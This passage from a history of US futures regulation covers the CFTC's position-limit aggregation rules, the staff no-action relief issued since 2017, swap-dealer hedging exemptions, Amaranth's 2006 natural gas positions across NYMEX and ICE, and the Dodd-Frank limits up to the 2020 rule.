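An example supports that warning. Suppose the limit is 2,000 contracts and a parent owns ten subsidiaries outright. Under the 2013 draft, the whole group would usually have shared one limit, because accounting rules normally require a parent to consolidate such subsidiaries. Under the 2015 version, if each subsidiary trades independently of the parent and the others, all eleven companies can hold 2,000 contracts each, for a total of 22,000.

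The CFTC answered that an owner and a company that meet its conditions are no more able to speculate together than two separate individuals. It told its staff to watch for new clusters of subsidiaries, notices that only appeared complete, and trading that looked coordinated after a filing. Affiliates that trade under an express or implied agreement still share a limit, even if they have filed a notice.

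Treating affiliated companies as unrelated traders is least convincing near delivery. The exemption for funds with independent account controllers does not apply to physically delivered contracts in the spot month, but the exemption for owned companies still does. If a spot-month limit equals a quarter of deliverable supply, a parent and four independent subsidiaries could together be long 125 percent of that supply. None of the five could plan a squeeze with the others, but the parent would collect most or all of the profit if a squeeze occurred.

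### What the agency refused to change

Many businesses wanted the CFTC to go further and count positions together only where one person controlled the trading. CME Group argued that the agency's precedents covered a 10 percent stake in a trading account, not a stake in a company with its own accounts. It also cited enforcement cases, including a 2010 order against the energy trader Vitol, as evidence that the agency had combined affiliates only when they shared control. The CFTC rejected both arguments, noting that the word "account" does not appear in the relevant part of the statute.

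Other commenters proposed raising the threshold to 25 or 50 percent. The Futures Industry Association (FIA), a trade group for brokers and other futures firms, said that a 10 percent threshold would produce "false positives", owners who had no influence but would still have to file. The agency replied that nobody had shown why another number would serve the purpose of limits better. It had no study supporting 10 percent either, so it was in effect leaving the burden of proof on those who wanted a change.

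The CFTC also declined to count a company's contracts only in proportion to the owner's stake. Stakes change when a company buys back shares, issues new ones or merges, and the agency thought tracking them every day would burden everyone. Supporters offered to report changes promptly, but the agency said none had explained how the method would work in practice.

### The conditions for independence

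All three sitting commissioners approved the final rule in December 2016, and it took effect on February 14, 2017. An owner with 10 percent or more of a company can exclude the company's positions if the two meet five conditions. Any other business whose positions the owner must count also has to be independent of the company, so a parent cannot qualify by keeping information about the company's trading from its own traders while another firm it controls can see it.

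To count separately, the owner and the company must not "have knowledge of the trading decisions of the other". The CFTC does not automatically treat an end-of-day position report as such knowledge. A parent that guarantees a subsidiary's debts may need the subsidiary's position to check a credit limit, and may receive it if nobody can use it to work out the subsidiary's strategy. Watching the position grow during the day is more of a problem, because a trader could trade in the same direction or avoid trading against it. A firm does not break the condition if it learns of an affiliate's trade only because it was the counterparty.

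Each side must also use a separately developed and independent trading system, which the CFTC defines as a process or method for deciding when to trade and in which direction. Affiliates can share the software that sends their orders to the exchange, as long as neither can see the other's trades. They can also use the same commercial trading program if they do not coordinate through it. The agency was concerned that two firms might each know that the other was running the same program with the same settings, and could then predict each other's trades and act together without communicating.

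Several commenters asked the CFTC to require separate "strategies" instead of separate "systems", so that a group could build one system for all its companies. The agency refused because it thought "strategy" was too narrow, covering only the decisions a trader makes in particular conditions. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy raised the possibility that companies with the same owner might buy the same trading algorithm. Because algorithms often trade with hardly any human intervention, these companies could end up trading in step without anyone intending it. Under the final rule's guidance, the question is whether firms could use the software to coordinate, so the guidance does not clearly cover two firms whose programs happen to match.

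The owner and the company must write and enforce procedures that keep each from learning about or receiving data on the other's trades. The procedures must include separate physical locations. The CFTC explained that the two could share a building and that locked doors with restricted access would generally be enough, but that giving supposedly independent traders their own desks would not. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cited research that found such barriers often fail inside financial conglomerates. The CFTC kept the condition, deleting only an outdated reference to "document routing".

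The two businesses may not share employees who control either one's trading decisions. They may share lawyers, accountants, risk managers and board members, as long as these people have no say in the trading. Researchers are harder to classify. The Managed Funds Association (MFA), which represents hedge funds and other investment managers, wanted shared researchers to be free to recommend trades. The CFTC responded by quoting its 1979 policy, under which regularly following another person's suggestions is evidence that the other person controls the account. Edward Epperson's purchases of wheat and soybeans on his father-in-law's advice in the 1960s would probably have been evidence of such control even without the loans.

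The last condition is that risk management systems must not let one firm share "its trades or its trading strategy" with employees who control the other's trading decisions. This applies to completed trades as well as plans. Risk managers may see both firms' positions, even in real time, for specified purposes such as enforcing a credit limit. They may also order a firm to cut a speculative position, but the CFTC says credit or compliance procedures set up beforehand should require the cut.

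This partly solves the problem that Judge Markey saw in the Hunts' soybean case, where the family could not obey a joint limit without pooling the reports that helped prove the case against it. A corporate group can have a risk office that knows the total position while its traders do not. It is difficult to keep the office's instructions from revealing the total, because a trader told to "sell 300 contracts today" may be able to guess what the affiliate holds.

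### Owners who cannot see inside the company

A minority owner may not know what trading system a company uses or who has keys to its trading room. MFA pointed out that this information can be very hard for an owner to get, for instance when the company is in another country. FIA added that some owners cannot make a company adopt written procedures.

In response, the CFTC added a phrase to the final rule that applies the conditions only to the extent that the owner "is aware or should be aware" of the company's practices. An owner is considered one that should be aware if it can in effect control the company or routinely gets relevant information about it. A passive investor that owns 12 percent of the company and has no inside knowledge can therefore certify only its own conduct.

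This is fair to passive investors, who would otherwise have to investigate a company to prove that they knew nothing about it. But it also means that some notices contain very little evidence of independence, because the owner mainly certifies that it has not investigated the company.

Groups that prefer to keep their traders in contact with each other can share a single limit instead. The CFTC described a holding company that gives each of three subsidiaries an internal cap of 30 percent of the federal limit and collects their positions at the close of business. With a limit of 2,000 contracts, each could hold 600. If all three exceeded their caps by 50 contracts on the same day, the group would hold 1,950 and still be within the limit. The drawback is that even when one subsidiary holds nothing, the other two have to stop at 600 until somebody changes the caps.

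### Holdings with the same strategy

The ownership test and the exemption for passive fund investors would still let a trader build a very large position by buying into many funds that all hold wheat in the same way. To prevent this, the CFTC wrote rule 150.4(a)(2), which requires a person who holds or controls positions in more than one account or pool with "substantially identical trading strategies" to add up their share of each.

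The rule applies to a stake of any size, and the other exemptions do not override it. If the 20 wheat funds in the earlier example follow the same strategy, the investor who owns 9 percent of each must now count 7,200 contracts instead of none.

The asset management arm of the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA AMG) thought the draft would have absurd results. An investor with $10,000 in each of two index funds worth $1 billion might have to count all the futures in both. The CFTC replied that investors would count only the contracts that their $20,000 represented, and it rewrote the text to make this clearer.

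So the agency uses proportional shares here, even though it rejected them for ordinary owners. The difference makes some sense, because a small investor in an index fund has no influence over its trades and bears only a share of its gains and losses. But fund investors' stakes keep changing too, which is the practical objection to proportional counting.

The rule does not define "substantially identical". The CFTC had given passive index funds as an example in 2011, but the final rule does not explain how an investor should judge less obvious cases, which two trade groups had asked about. The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds and similar companies, had argued that two strategies are not identical if they do not necessarily lead to the same trades.

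The rule also combines only the holdings of one person. Better Markets wanted the CFTC to treat everyone who follows a commodity index as acting under an implied agreement, since they buy and sell together according to a published program, but the agency did not. A thousand unrelated investors who follow the same index therefore each have a separate limit, even though their combined effect on the price may resemble that of one very large trader.

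### A worked example

Suppose a fund, F, is long 1,000 contracts in a market where the limit is 2,000. F owns 12 percent of company A, which is long 800, and 8 percent of company B, which is long 900. F also controls company C's trading, and C is long 500. All the contracts are for the same month, and none of them are hedges.

| | A not exempt | A exempt | A exempt, but A and B use the same strategy |
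|---|---|---|---|
| F's own contracts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A (12 percent owned) | 800 | 0 | 96 |
| B (8 percent owned) | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| C (controlled) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 2,300 | 1,500 | 1,668 |
| Compared with the limit | 300 over | 500 under | 332 under |

At first F must count all 800 of A's contracts because it owns more than 10 percent of A. It can ignore B's contracts, although B is the larger trader, because its stake in B is too small and it has no control over B. It must count all of C's contracts whether or not it owns any of C. F is therefore 300 contracts over the limit and would have to sell some of its own, tell C to sell, or persuade A to sell.

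If F and A meet the conditions for independence, A's contracts no longer count toward the total and F can hold 500 more. But A must also be independent of C. If the person who trades for C can see A's orders, the exemption fails and the total returns to 2,300, even if nobody at F has ever seen those orders.

In the last column, A and B have each bought the same trading program from an outside supplier. F was not involved, so A can still qualify as independent of F. But because F holds interests in two sets of positions with the same strategy, it must count 12 percent of A's contracts and 8 percent of B's, which adds 168 to its total.

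### Underwriters, dealers and conflicting laws

Some owners are exempt because of why they hold the shares. An investment bank that is selling a company's new stock may be left with 15 percent of it for a few weeks, but it does not have to count the company's futures while the shares are part of an unsold allotment. A registered broker-dealer gets similar relief for shares it acquires in the normal course of dealing, but not for shares it keeps as an investment, and only if it has no actual knowledge of the company's trading decisions.

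Another exemption covers owners who could break the law by learning the positions they would have to count. For example, two competing grain merchants might violate antitrust law by exchanging their positions, even if one owns part of the other. The 2011 version covered only sharing that would violate federal law. The CFTC later added state and foreign law, but not city or county law. It also extended the exemption to sharing that would create a "reasonable risk" of a violation, because companies should not have to break a law to find out whether it applied.

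To use this exemption, the owner must not actually know the information and must send the CFTC a legal memorandum explaining the risk. Better Markets wanted a formal opinion from a lawyer, which would have made somebody more clearly accountable for the claim. The CFTC thought this would be expensive and add little, and allowed a company's own employee to write the memorandum. Trade associations can also commission one for all their members if it is clear how the risk applies to each.

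The agency turned down requests for special treatment of pension plans, index funds and companies that acquire a stake temporarily through foreclosure. It thought defining each category would be more complicated than filing a notice.

### What the notice contains

Owners of independent companies must file a notice, as must those using the exemptions for outside managers, brokers' customer programs and conflicting laws, but underwriters and broker-dealers do not have to. The notice briefly describes the circumstances and includes a senior officer's certification that the conditions are met. The notice takes effect on filing, and the owner has to update it only after a material change. The CFTC can ask for proof later and can withdraw the exemption if the owner does not meet the conditions.

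Commenters wanted three months after an acquisition to investigate the new company. The final rule gives buyers 60 days, and a notice filed in that time takes effect from the date of the purchase. An owner who was entitled to an exemption but forgot to file has five business days after discovering the mistake to do so. Filing late is still a violation, but not a violation of the position limit.

An owner that honestly but wrongly believed it qualified gets no such leniency. If a company's traders were sharing their plans with the parent's traders all along, the positions count together from the beginning. Industry groups asked the CFTC to combine them only from the day it found the problem, but the agency refused. This follows the strict liability that the Seventh Circuit applied to the Hunts.

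The CFTC estimated that 240 businesses would file 340 notices a year at a total cost of about $1.1 million. A typical owner of independent companies would spend 36 hours and $5,760. These are small sums for firms large enough to approach a federal limit, and the CFTC used them to justify keeping the threshold at 10 percent. It said the notices would help its staff monitor the exemptions. It also refused to let passive investors skip the filing, saying that an exception could make evasion easier.

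### Staff relief since 2017

Owners have never had to file these notices routinely. On February 6, 2017, eight days before the rule took effect, the CFTC's Division of Market Oversight issued a no-action letter, which is a promise by staff not to recommend enforcement against people who break a rule in specified ways. Davis Polk's *CFTC Staff Extends Position Limit Aggregation Relief* explains that the new rule created filing requirements and questions of interpretation for asset managers and funds. Staff have extended the relief ever since.

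| Letter | Issued | Relief ends |
|---|---|---|
| 17-06 | February 2017 | August 14, 2017 |
| 17-37 | August 2017 | August 12, 2019 |
| 19-19 | July 2019 | August 12, 2022 |
| 22-09 | August 2022 | August 12, 2025, or earlier if a new rule adopts the relief |
| 25-21 | July 2025 | When a new rule takes effect or requires compliance, whichever is later |

The first letter suspended only the notices. Letter 17-37 went much further, and CFTC's *Extension of No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* (2022) lists its terms:

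- An owner files a notice only if the CFTC or an exchange asks for one, generally within five business days, and only about the company or account in question.
- The ban on knowing the other firm's decisions covers only derivatives trading, so a parent and its subsidiary can discuss purchases of physical grain.
- The owner certifies that it does not control the company's derivatives trading or routinely see information about it. It does not have to say whether it could.
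- Some unregistered advisers, and some clients outside the listed categories, can use the exemption for outside managers.
- Staff will not recommend enforcing the identical-strategies rule unless the person used several accounts or pools to "willfully circumvent" the limits.

The change from "could" to "does" matters most for majority owners. A parent that owns all of a company can nearly always replace its managers and take over its trading. The 2016 rule held such an owner responsible for what it should have known about the company, but under the letters it can certify what it does now and leave out its power to take over the trading.

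The relief on identical strategies also brings back the question of intent, which the Seventh Circuit had set aside in the Hunts' soybean case. Under the staff's policy, an investor who has spread a huge position across 20 matching index funds runs little risk unless somebody can prove the investor's intent. The evidence would probably be an email or an odd pattern of purchases, and an investor with a plausible reason to like index funds would be hard to challenge. The rule still has no intent requirement, and the letters express only the views of the division's staff, so the commissioners could in principle take a stricter line.

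The relief on notices is hard to reconcile with the CFTC's reasons for requiring them. In December 2016 the agency said that allowing owners to skip the filing could increase evasion, but less than two months later its staff allowed them to skip it. Staff can still demand a notice from anyone, but they first have to suspect that two traders are connected. The CFTC had also said in 2016 that its ownership reports could not replace the aggregation rules, partly because some owned companies might not file them.

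The practical argument for the relief is that most notices would have described companies nowhere near a limit, and that staff have better uses for their time. Several exchanges already asked for notices only when they wanted them. But in the 2022 letter, five years after the relief began, CFTC staff were still evaluating whether it hindered their surveillance. They also cited a rule published in January 2021 that extended federal limits to more commodities and to traders who had never faced them. Some parts of that rule did not bind traders until January 2023.

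In June 2025, FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG asked for another extension in *No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2025). MFA, which represents fund managers, said that the relief had worked well for nearly eight years and urged the agency to make it permanent. This is useful evidence about the cost of compliance, but fund managers are not well placed to know whether the agency has missed anything because notices were not filed.

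The staff agreed the next month. According to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025), the latest extension, unlike the earlier ones, has no expiration date. It therefore remains in effect unless a new rule replaces it or the staff withdraw it. The earlier deadlines had made the staff reconsider the relief every two or three years.

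## Hedging exemptions, softer limits and the Amaranth collapse, 1991 to 2010

Aggregation rules matter only to traders subject to a fixed limit. In the 2000s several firms built very large positions in their own names. Some had hedging exemptions, while others traded in contract months or on markets that had no fixed limit.

### What makes a hedge bona fide

A futures position is exempt from the limit as a bona fide hedge only if it offsets a price risk from the trader's own business. The CFTC's 1977 definition, which the agency has since narrowed, referred to risks "incidental to commercial cash or spot operations", meaning dealings in the actual goods. The trader also had to build and close the position in an orderly way.

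A mill that has promised flour at a fixed price can hedge by buying wheat futures, which offset its loss if wheat prices rise. A pension fund that buys the same futures because it expects inflation is speculating, since it has no flour to sell and so no such loss to offset.

Berkovitz describes how the hedging exemption widened. In 1956 Congress let more firms hedge needs they expected but had not yet contracted for. In 1974 it repealed the statute's definition of hedging and let the CFTC write its own.

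By the mid-1980s institutional investors were using futures on financial instruments to manage their risks, and congressional committees urged the CFTC to accommodate them. The agency announced in July 1987 that a hedge could be any strategy that reduced a firm's risk, including risks on its balance sheet, even if it did not substitute for a later purchase or sale of the commodity. A few months later the CFTC allowed exchanges to exempt such positions in financial futures from position limits, case by case. In 1991 its staff applied the same reasoning to grain.

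### The swap dealer's exemption

J. Aron, the commodity trading business of Goldman Sachs, asked for an exemption. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Whether To Eliminate the Bona Fide Hedge Exemption* (2009) recounts the transaction. A large pension fund wanted the returns of an index of commodity futures, and J. Aron planned to provide them through a swap, a private agreement to exchange payments. If the index rose, J. Aron would owe the fund money. To protect itself, it would buy the futures in the index, but it would need more wheat, corn and soybean contracts than the federal limits allowed. The CFTC's staff granted the exemption.

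Suppose a pension fund wants to profit from a rise in wheat prices on 10,000 contracts, or 50 million bushels, but the limit is 6,500 contracts. Instead of buying futures itself, it signs a swap with a dealer for the full amount, and the dealer buys 10,000 futures. If wheat then rises 20 cents a bushel, the dealer gains $10 million on the futures, pays $10 million to the fund, and breaks even. The fund in effect holds 10,000 contracts, 3,500 more than the limit allows. It could also buy another 6,500 futures in its own name.

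J. Aron's risk was real because it would owe money to an outsider, the pension fund. By contrast, the government had refused in 1954 to treat Corn Products' sales to its own subsidiary as a risk, because any loss stayed within the group. But the pension fund's purpose was speculative, and the CFTC acknowledged in 2009 that the fund could not have obtained a hedging exemption for the same futures because it had no commercial business in the commodities. The staff had considered the risk to J. Aron, which held the futures, but ignored where that risk came from.

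There was a reasonable case for the dealers' exemption. Dealers also sell swaps to commercial firms that want protection tailored to their business, and they use futures to cover the risk left after their clients' swaps partly cancel out. The CFTC's staff concluded in 2008 that a dealer's futures trades were "essentially an amalgam of hedging and speculation by their clients". Abolishing the exemption would therefore have made hedging harder for some of the businesses that the limits are not meant to restrict.

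The staff attached three conditions to J. Aron's exemption and the similar ones that followed:

- The futures had to offset a specific price risk.
- Their dollar value could not exceed the value of that risk.
- The dealer could not hold them into the spot month.

The last condition removed most of the danger of a corner, but it did not address the other argument for limits, that a very large position can disturb prices at any time.

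In 2006 two managers of index funds asked for similar treatment. The CFTC's staff decided the funds were not hedging, because their exposure came from a promise to investors to follow an index, not from a swap. But it thought the funds were useful and promised not to enforce the limits against them if they traded passively, did not use leverage and stayed out of the delivery month. The ban on leverage was meant to prevent the kind of forced selling that had followed the Hunts' margin calls. In 2007 the CFTC proposed an exemption that would also have covered pension funds directly, but withdrew it in 2008.

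A Senate investigation of the wheat market found that the CFTC had let some index traders hold 10,000, 26,000 and even 53,000 contracts, when the standard limit was 6,500, according to Baking Business' *Senate report calls for tighter limits on index trader activity*. Six traders with waivers could together hold 130,000 contracts (eFeedLink, 2009), compared with 39,000 under the standard limit.

These firms were a large part of the market. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published figures showing that index traders held between 32 and 51.8 percent of the long contracts in CME's wheat market from 2006 to mid-2009. Seven of the ten largest index traders were swap dealers affiliated with banks. Whether their buying raised prices is a separate dispute, but a limit can do little to restrain a market when it exempts so much of one side.

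The investigators recommended phasing out the waivers. In September 2008, the CFTC had made a narrower preliminary recommendation, which would let a dealer keep a limited exemption if it reported any noncommercial client whose swaps reached a certain size, or certified that none of these clients exceeded the limits. Dealers would have had to look at the speculators behind their swaps, but a client could still have divided its business among several dealers. A client with swaps equivalent to 5,000 wheat contracts at each of four dealers would have had 20,000 in all while staying under the 6,500 limit at each one. Each dealer would have seen only its own part of the position, as the Hunts' silver brokers had.

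### Accountability levels

While the staff was exempting dealers from limits on grain, the CFTC was letting exchanges replace fixed limits in other markets. In January 1992 it approved the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's request to use "position accountability" for foreign currencies and three-month Eurodollars, which are futures on the interest rate for dollar deposits outside the United States. The CFTC reasoned that these markets had become so large and easy to trade that fixed limits might no longer be necessary.

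In the most liquid markets, a trader who reached the accountability level only had to give the exchange information when asked. In somewhat less liquid markets, the trader also agreed in advance to stop adding to the position if the exchange ordered it. In June 1992 the CFTC extended this stricter version to certain metals and energy products, some of which it considered at least as liquid as the financial contracts.

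The CFTC kept fixed spot-month limits for these physical commodities. A market can have hundreds of thousands of contracts outstanding and still have little metal or fuel at the delivery point, so heavy trading does not protect against a squeeze.

At first each exchange needed an exemption from the rule requiring limits before it could use accountability instead. In 1999 the CFTC wrote accountability into its regulations for any contract that had traded for at least a year and met thresholds for volume and open interest. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 required exchanges, as a condition of operating, to adopt "position limitations or position accountability" where "necessary and appropriate". The CFTC kept its own power to impose limits.

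In Berkovitz's figures for 2010, Comex silver had a limit of 1,500 contracts in the spot month and an accountability level of 6,000 for a single month or all months combined. A speculator who held 1,501 contracts in the spot month had broken the limit, whatever the reason. Holding 6,001 contracts for later months was not a violation unless the trader refused to cooperate with Comex, which could ask about the position, the strategy behind it and any hedging, and could order the trader to stop buying.

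NYSE Liffe US, another exchange that traded silver, used the same figure of 6,000 contracts as a fixed limit. Exceeding it was a violation there, whereas the other exchange might respond by questioning the trader.

Talking to a trader lets an exchange allow for options that offset the futures, or for a market so large that 6,000 contracts hardly matter. But the result depends on whether the exchange's staff ask the right questions, have enough information to judge the answers, and are willing to say no to a good customer. An accountability level would have brought the Hunts' silver futures to the exchanges' attention in 1979, but it would not by itself have required the family to sell any.

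### Amaranth's natural gas

Amaranth Advisors was an $8 billion hedge fund in Greenwich, Connecticut. In 2006 it bet heavily that natural gas for the coming winter would become much more expensive than gas for the months before and after. For example, it bought contracts for March 2007 and sold contracts for April.

The most detailed account of Amaranth's trading is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), which draws on millions of trades. The fund held as many as 100,000 contracts in a single month, representing a trillion cubic feet of gas, or about 5 percent of what the United States used in a year. A one-cent price change altered the value of such a position by $10 million. At times Amaranth held 40 percent of the open interest in all the winter months on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), and as much as 75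 percent in the November contract.

NYMEX had a fixed limit of 1,000 gas contracts for the last three days of trading and an accountability level of 12,000 before that. Amaranth exceeded the level almost every month, and NYMEX repeatedly raised it.

| Date in 2006 | What NYMEX found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 13 | 3,646 contracts near expiry, against an allowance of 2,500 | A warning letter |
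| April 7 | About 32,000 contracts for May, above a level already raised to 25,000 | An official advised against a further increase |
| May 31 | 8,488 and 3,363 contracts on two days near expiry, against 2,500 | A second warning, part of which NYMEX later withdrew |
| June 1 | A net long position of about 34,000 | An official recommended raising the level to 40,000 |
| August 8–11 | About 45 percent of open interest for September and 63 percent for October | An order to reduce both |

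Even the fixed limit was fairly soft. In its letters, NYMEX called the allowance of 2,500 a "hedge exempt" limit, although Amaranth was speculating on gas prices. Its policy was also to send warning letters for the first two violations.

The outcome of the accountability reviews depended on how NYMEX measured the market. In June Amaranth had 79 percent of the open interest in futures for March 2008, but only 39 percent when the exchange also counted options and swaps. NYMEX preferred the broader measure and took no action. Both figures were accurate, so an official who wanted to avoid a confrontation could choose the lower one. A limit set as a fixed number of contracts gives officials less discretion to do this.

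NYMEX also could not see all of Amaranth's gas positions. The fund also traded on the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), an electronic market whose gas swaps paid out in cash at NYMEX's final futures price. Traders used these swaps and NYMEX futures interchangeably. But the 2000 act had exempted electronic markets in energy and metals that were open only to large traders, a provision critics called the "Enron loophole" after the energy company that asked for it. ICE had no position limits or accountability levels and no duty to monitor trading, and the CFTC had no authority to set limits there.

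| Amaranth on July 24, 2006 | On NYMEX | On ICE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | 54,074 short | 16,879 short | 70,953 short |
| October 2006 | 24,136 long | 21,881 short | 2,255 long |
| January 2007 | 48,692 long | 25,605 long | 74,297 long |

Officials who looked at only one exchange could underestimate or overestimate a trader's position. NYMEX saw about three quarters of Amaranth's position in the September contract and two thirds of its position in the January contract. In the October contract, it saw a large long position that Amaranth had almost entirely offset on ICE. If NYMEX had ordered the fund to sell its October contracts, the sale would have made the fund's overall position less balanced.

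### From NYMEX to ICE

On August 8 NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its short position in September gas, and said it was generally comfortable with a customer holding no more than about a third of the market. Amaranth moved many of the contracts into October, so NYMEX objected to its October position as well. By August 11 the fund was short about 22,000 September futures on NYMEX, or 29 percent of the open interest, which satisfied the exchange.

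Amaranth had obeyed the order, but while reducing its futures it sold a similar number of September and October swaps on ICE. It soon sold more. At the end of August it was short nearly 100,000 September contracts, mostly on ICE, when NYMEX's limit of 1,000 applied to its futures. Brian Hunter, the fund's chief energy trader, had written to another trader in April that one nice thing about ICE was that it had "no expiration limits".

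The order therefore changed where Amaranth held its position but hardly affected the position's size. Unlike Arthur Cutten, Amaranth traded under its own name, but no official knew its total position because nobody was responsible for adding its NYMEX and ICE holdings together. A strict limit on NYMEX alone would probably have led the fund to move to ICE sooner.

On August 29, the last day of trading for September gas, NYMEX asked Amaranth not to trade heavily in the final half hour, which set the closing price. Amaranth sold nearly 16,000 contracts on ICE before stopping at about 1:15 p.m. Another hedge fund, Centaurus, had been buying on a similar scale and kept buying after Amaranth stopped. The price rose about 60 cents in the last hour, and Amaranth lost almost $600 million that day.

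Amaranth complained to NYMEX that somebody had manipulated the price. The subcommittee agreed that supply and demand did not explain the jump, but said the same complaint could apply to Amaranth's own selling earlier in the day. When Hunter predicted that the CFTC would investigate, another trader replied that it was "no big deal" until the agency monitored swaps.

The fund still finished August with a profit. Its problem was margin, as it had been for the Hunts. The deposits it had to post rose from about $2 billion in mid-August to more than $3 billion by September 8. Through the summer Amaranth had helped hold prices up by buying more whenever they fell, but it no longer had the cash to keep buying. The gap between the prices of March and April gas shrank from $2.49 on August 25 to 58 cents on September 21. Amaranth sold its energy positions to JPMorgan Chase and another hedge fund, Citadel,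 on September 20, and then liquidated the rest of its portfolio.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put Amaranth's loss on natural gas at more than $2 billion between late August and the middle of September. A news account, *Amaranth distorted US natgas prices* (2007), reported that the fund had lost $6.4 billion before it folded.

### Did Amaranth drive the price?

The subcommittee's majority staff concluded that Amaranth had caused the unusually large gap between winter and summer prices. The staff's best evidence is from July 31, when the fund bought more than 10,000 March futures and sold about as many April futures, accounting for almost 70 percent of NYMEX's volume in each. It made similar trades on ICE. The gap between March and April prices widened by 72 cents that day. MotherRock, a $300 million hedge fund that had bet the other way, could not meet its margin call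 and soon closed.

The minority staff was less certain. It thought Amaranth might at times have been responding to the market. It also thought prices could have fallen in September simply because the hurricane season was ending quietly and forecasters expected a warm winter. Hurricanes had badly damaged gas production a year earlier, so a high price for winter gas was not absurd in July.

Other defenders of the market argued that market discipline had worked, since a reckless fund had failed without damaging the system. In *Amaranth Autopsy*, Giberson interpreted the Senate report mainly as a story about luck, in which the fund took some chances in 2005 that paid off. In his view, Amaranth's investors were the ones who needed protection, and they could have protected themselves by asking harder questions.

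There is strong evidence that Amaranth had a large effect on prices on particular days, but its effect over the whole summer is harder to estimate. When the fund was looking for a buyer in September, the head of Centaurus told Hunter that the March–April gap was still $1 only because of Amaranth's position. He offered 45 to 60 cents, and within days the gap was 58 cents. But he was bidding for the position, so he had an incentive to call it overpriced. A forced sale can also push a price below its normal level, so the fall does not measure how far Amaranth had raised it.

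The claim that nobody else was hurt is weaker. The Municipal Gas Authority of Georgia, which had to buy part of its winter gas in advance, said its customers paid $18 million more than the eventual market price. Any hedger who buys before prices drop takes such a loss, so Amaranth may not have caused all of it. But some of the authority's members then hedged less because they no longer trusted the price, which is the kind of harm that position limits are meant to prevent.

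### The 2008 act

The majority and minority staffs disagreed about prices but agreed on the remedy. Both wanted ICE to operate under the same rules as NYMEX, because the two markets traded equivalent products and neither exchange's figures could be understood without the other's.

Congress did some of this in the CFTC Reauthorization Act of 2008, part of that year's farm bill. If the CFTC found that a contract on an exempt electronic market performed a "significant price discovery function", meaning that it helped set the price for the wider market, the market had to adopt position limits or accountability levels for it. The CFTC could also set its own limits on the contract. Under the 2000 act, a similar finding had only required a market to publish price and volume data, and by mid-2007 the CFTC had never made such a finding.

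The act closed the gap for each contract only after the CFTC had made its finding. It also let electronic markets choose accountability levels, the softer control that had not restrained Amaranth on NYMEX. If two exchanges each set a level of 12,000 contracts and counted only their own, a trader could hold 24,000 before either exchange questioned the position. Regulators still had to combine positions across exchanges, as the subcommittee had recommended.

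These limits still did not cover swaps that traders negotiated privately instead of on an exchange. The minority staff had warned in 2007 that stricter rules for electronic markets might drive traders to such deals, which are even harder for regulators to see.

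## The limits now in force and how they are calculated, 2010 to 2026

Congress extended position limits to swaps in the Dodd-Frank Act, the overhaul of financial regulation that followed the 2008 crisis. As the notes to the U.S. Code's *Excessive speculation* record, the act left the old text of section 4a largely in place as paragraph 1 and added six new paragraphs on July 21, 2010. The main changes were:

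- The CFTC "shall" set limits for futures and options on physical commodities, "as appropriate", within 180 days for energy and metals and 270 days for farm products.
- A similar instruction covers swaps that are economically equivalent to those futures.
- Some limits must apply to a trader's combined position across exchanges and swaps, which nobody had been adding up in Amaranth's case.
- Hedges in physical commodities must meet a definition in the statute itself. Since 1974 Congress had left that definition to the CFTC.

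The new text also required the CFTC to balance several aims. Limits should curb excessive speculation and deter corners without disrupting prices, driving trading abroad, or leaving too few speculators for hedgers to trade with.

### The 2011 rule and ISDA v. CFTC

The CFTC missed both deadlines and adopted a rule for 28 commodities on October 18, 2011, by three votes to two. Michael Dunn, who cast the deciding vote, called position limits "a sideshow" and said nobody had given the agency reliable economic analysis to support them. He voted for the rule because he believed Congress had required it.

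Two trade associations, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, sued. They argued that the CFTC first had to find that limits were necessary. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2012) sets out how each side read the statute:

| Words in the statute | CFTC's reading | Trade associations' reading |
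|---|---|---|
| "shall", with deadlines | Limits are compulsory | Gather evidence quickly, then set limits where they are needed |
| "in accordance with the standards set forth in paragraph (1)" | Follow paragraph 1's rules for combining accounts | Also follow its requirement to find limits necessary |
| "as appropriate" | The CFTC chooses the level | The CFTC chooses whether to have a limit at all |

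Judge Robert Wilkins held that paragraph 1, taken alone, plainly requires the regulator to find that limits are necessary before setting them. Since 1936, the paragraph has authorized, in nearly the same words, the limits that the regulator "finds are necessary", and regulators made such findings for 45 years, starting with the grain order of 1938. But Wilkins could not tell whether Congress had carried that requirement over into the new paragraphs.

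The statute's deadlines and its references to limits "required" under the new provisions supported the CFTC's reading. Nineteen senators also told the court that Congress had meant limits to be mandatory. But the CFTC's reading gave little meaning to the phrase about "standards". The agency argued that "as appropriate" referred to the nearest words, the amount of a position. In another paragraph, however, the nearest word is "shall", so the same argument would let the agency decide whether to act.

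Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts at the time accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The D.C. Circuit did so only if the agency had recognized the ambiguity and used its own judgment, but the CFTC had written that Congress "did not give the Commission a choice". Judge Wilkins therefore vacated the rule on September 28, 2012, before it took effect, and sent it back to the agency without deciding which reading of the law was right. A judge facing the same question today would have to decide that, because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

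The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because the associations accepted that the CFTC could set limits before any harm occurred. They said it first had to make an informed judgment that excessive speculation was reasonably likely to cause trouble in a particular market and that limits would help without undue cost. But according to Dunn, the agency had no good evidence for such a judgment. If he had thought he had a choice, he might well have voted no, and the rule would then have failed.

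The decision left in place the higher limits that the 2011 rule had set for nine farm contracts. The CFTC appealed and filed its brief in April 2013. It published a new proposal that December and two more in 2016, but none of the three became final.

### What the 2020 rule covers

The CFTC approved the current rule on October 15, 2020, again by three votes to two. This time it decided that the statute does require a finding of necessity, and it made one for 25 "core" contracts, all of which end in physical delivery:

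| Group | Commodities | When federal limits apply |
|---|---|---|
| Nine farm contracts with older limits | Corn, oats, soybeans, soybean meal, soybean oil, cotton and three kinds of wheat | All months |
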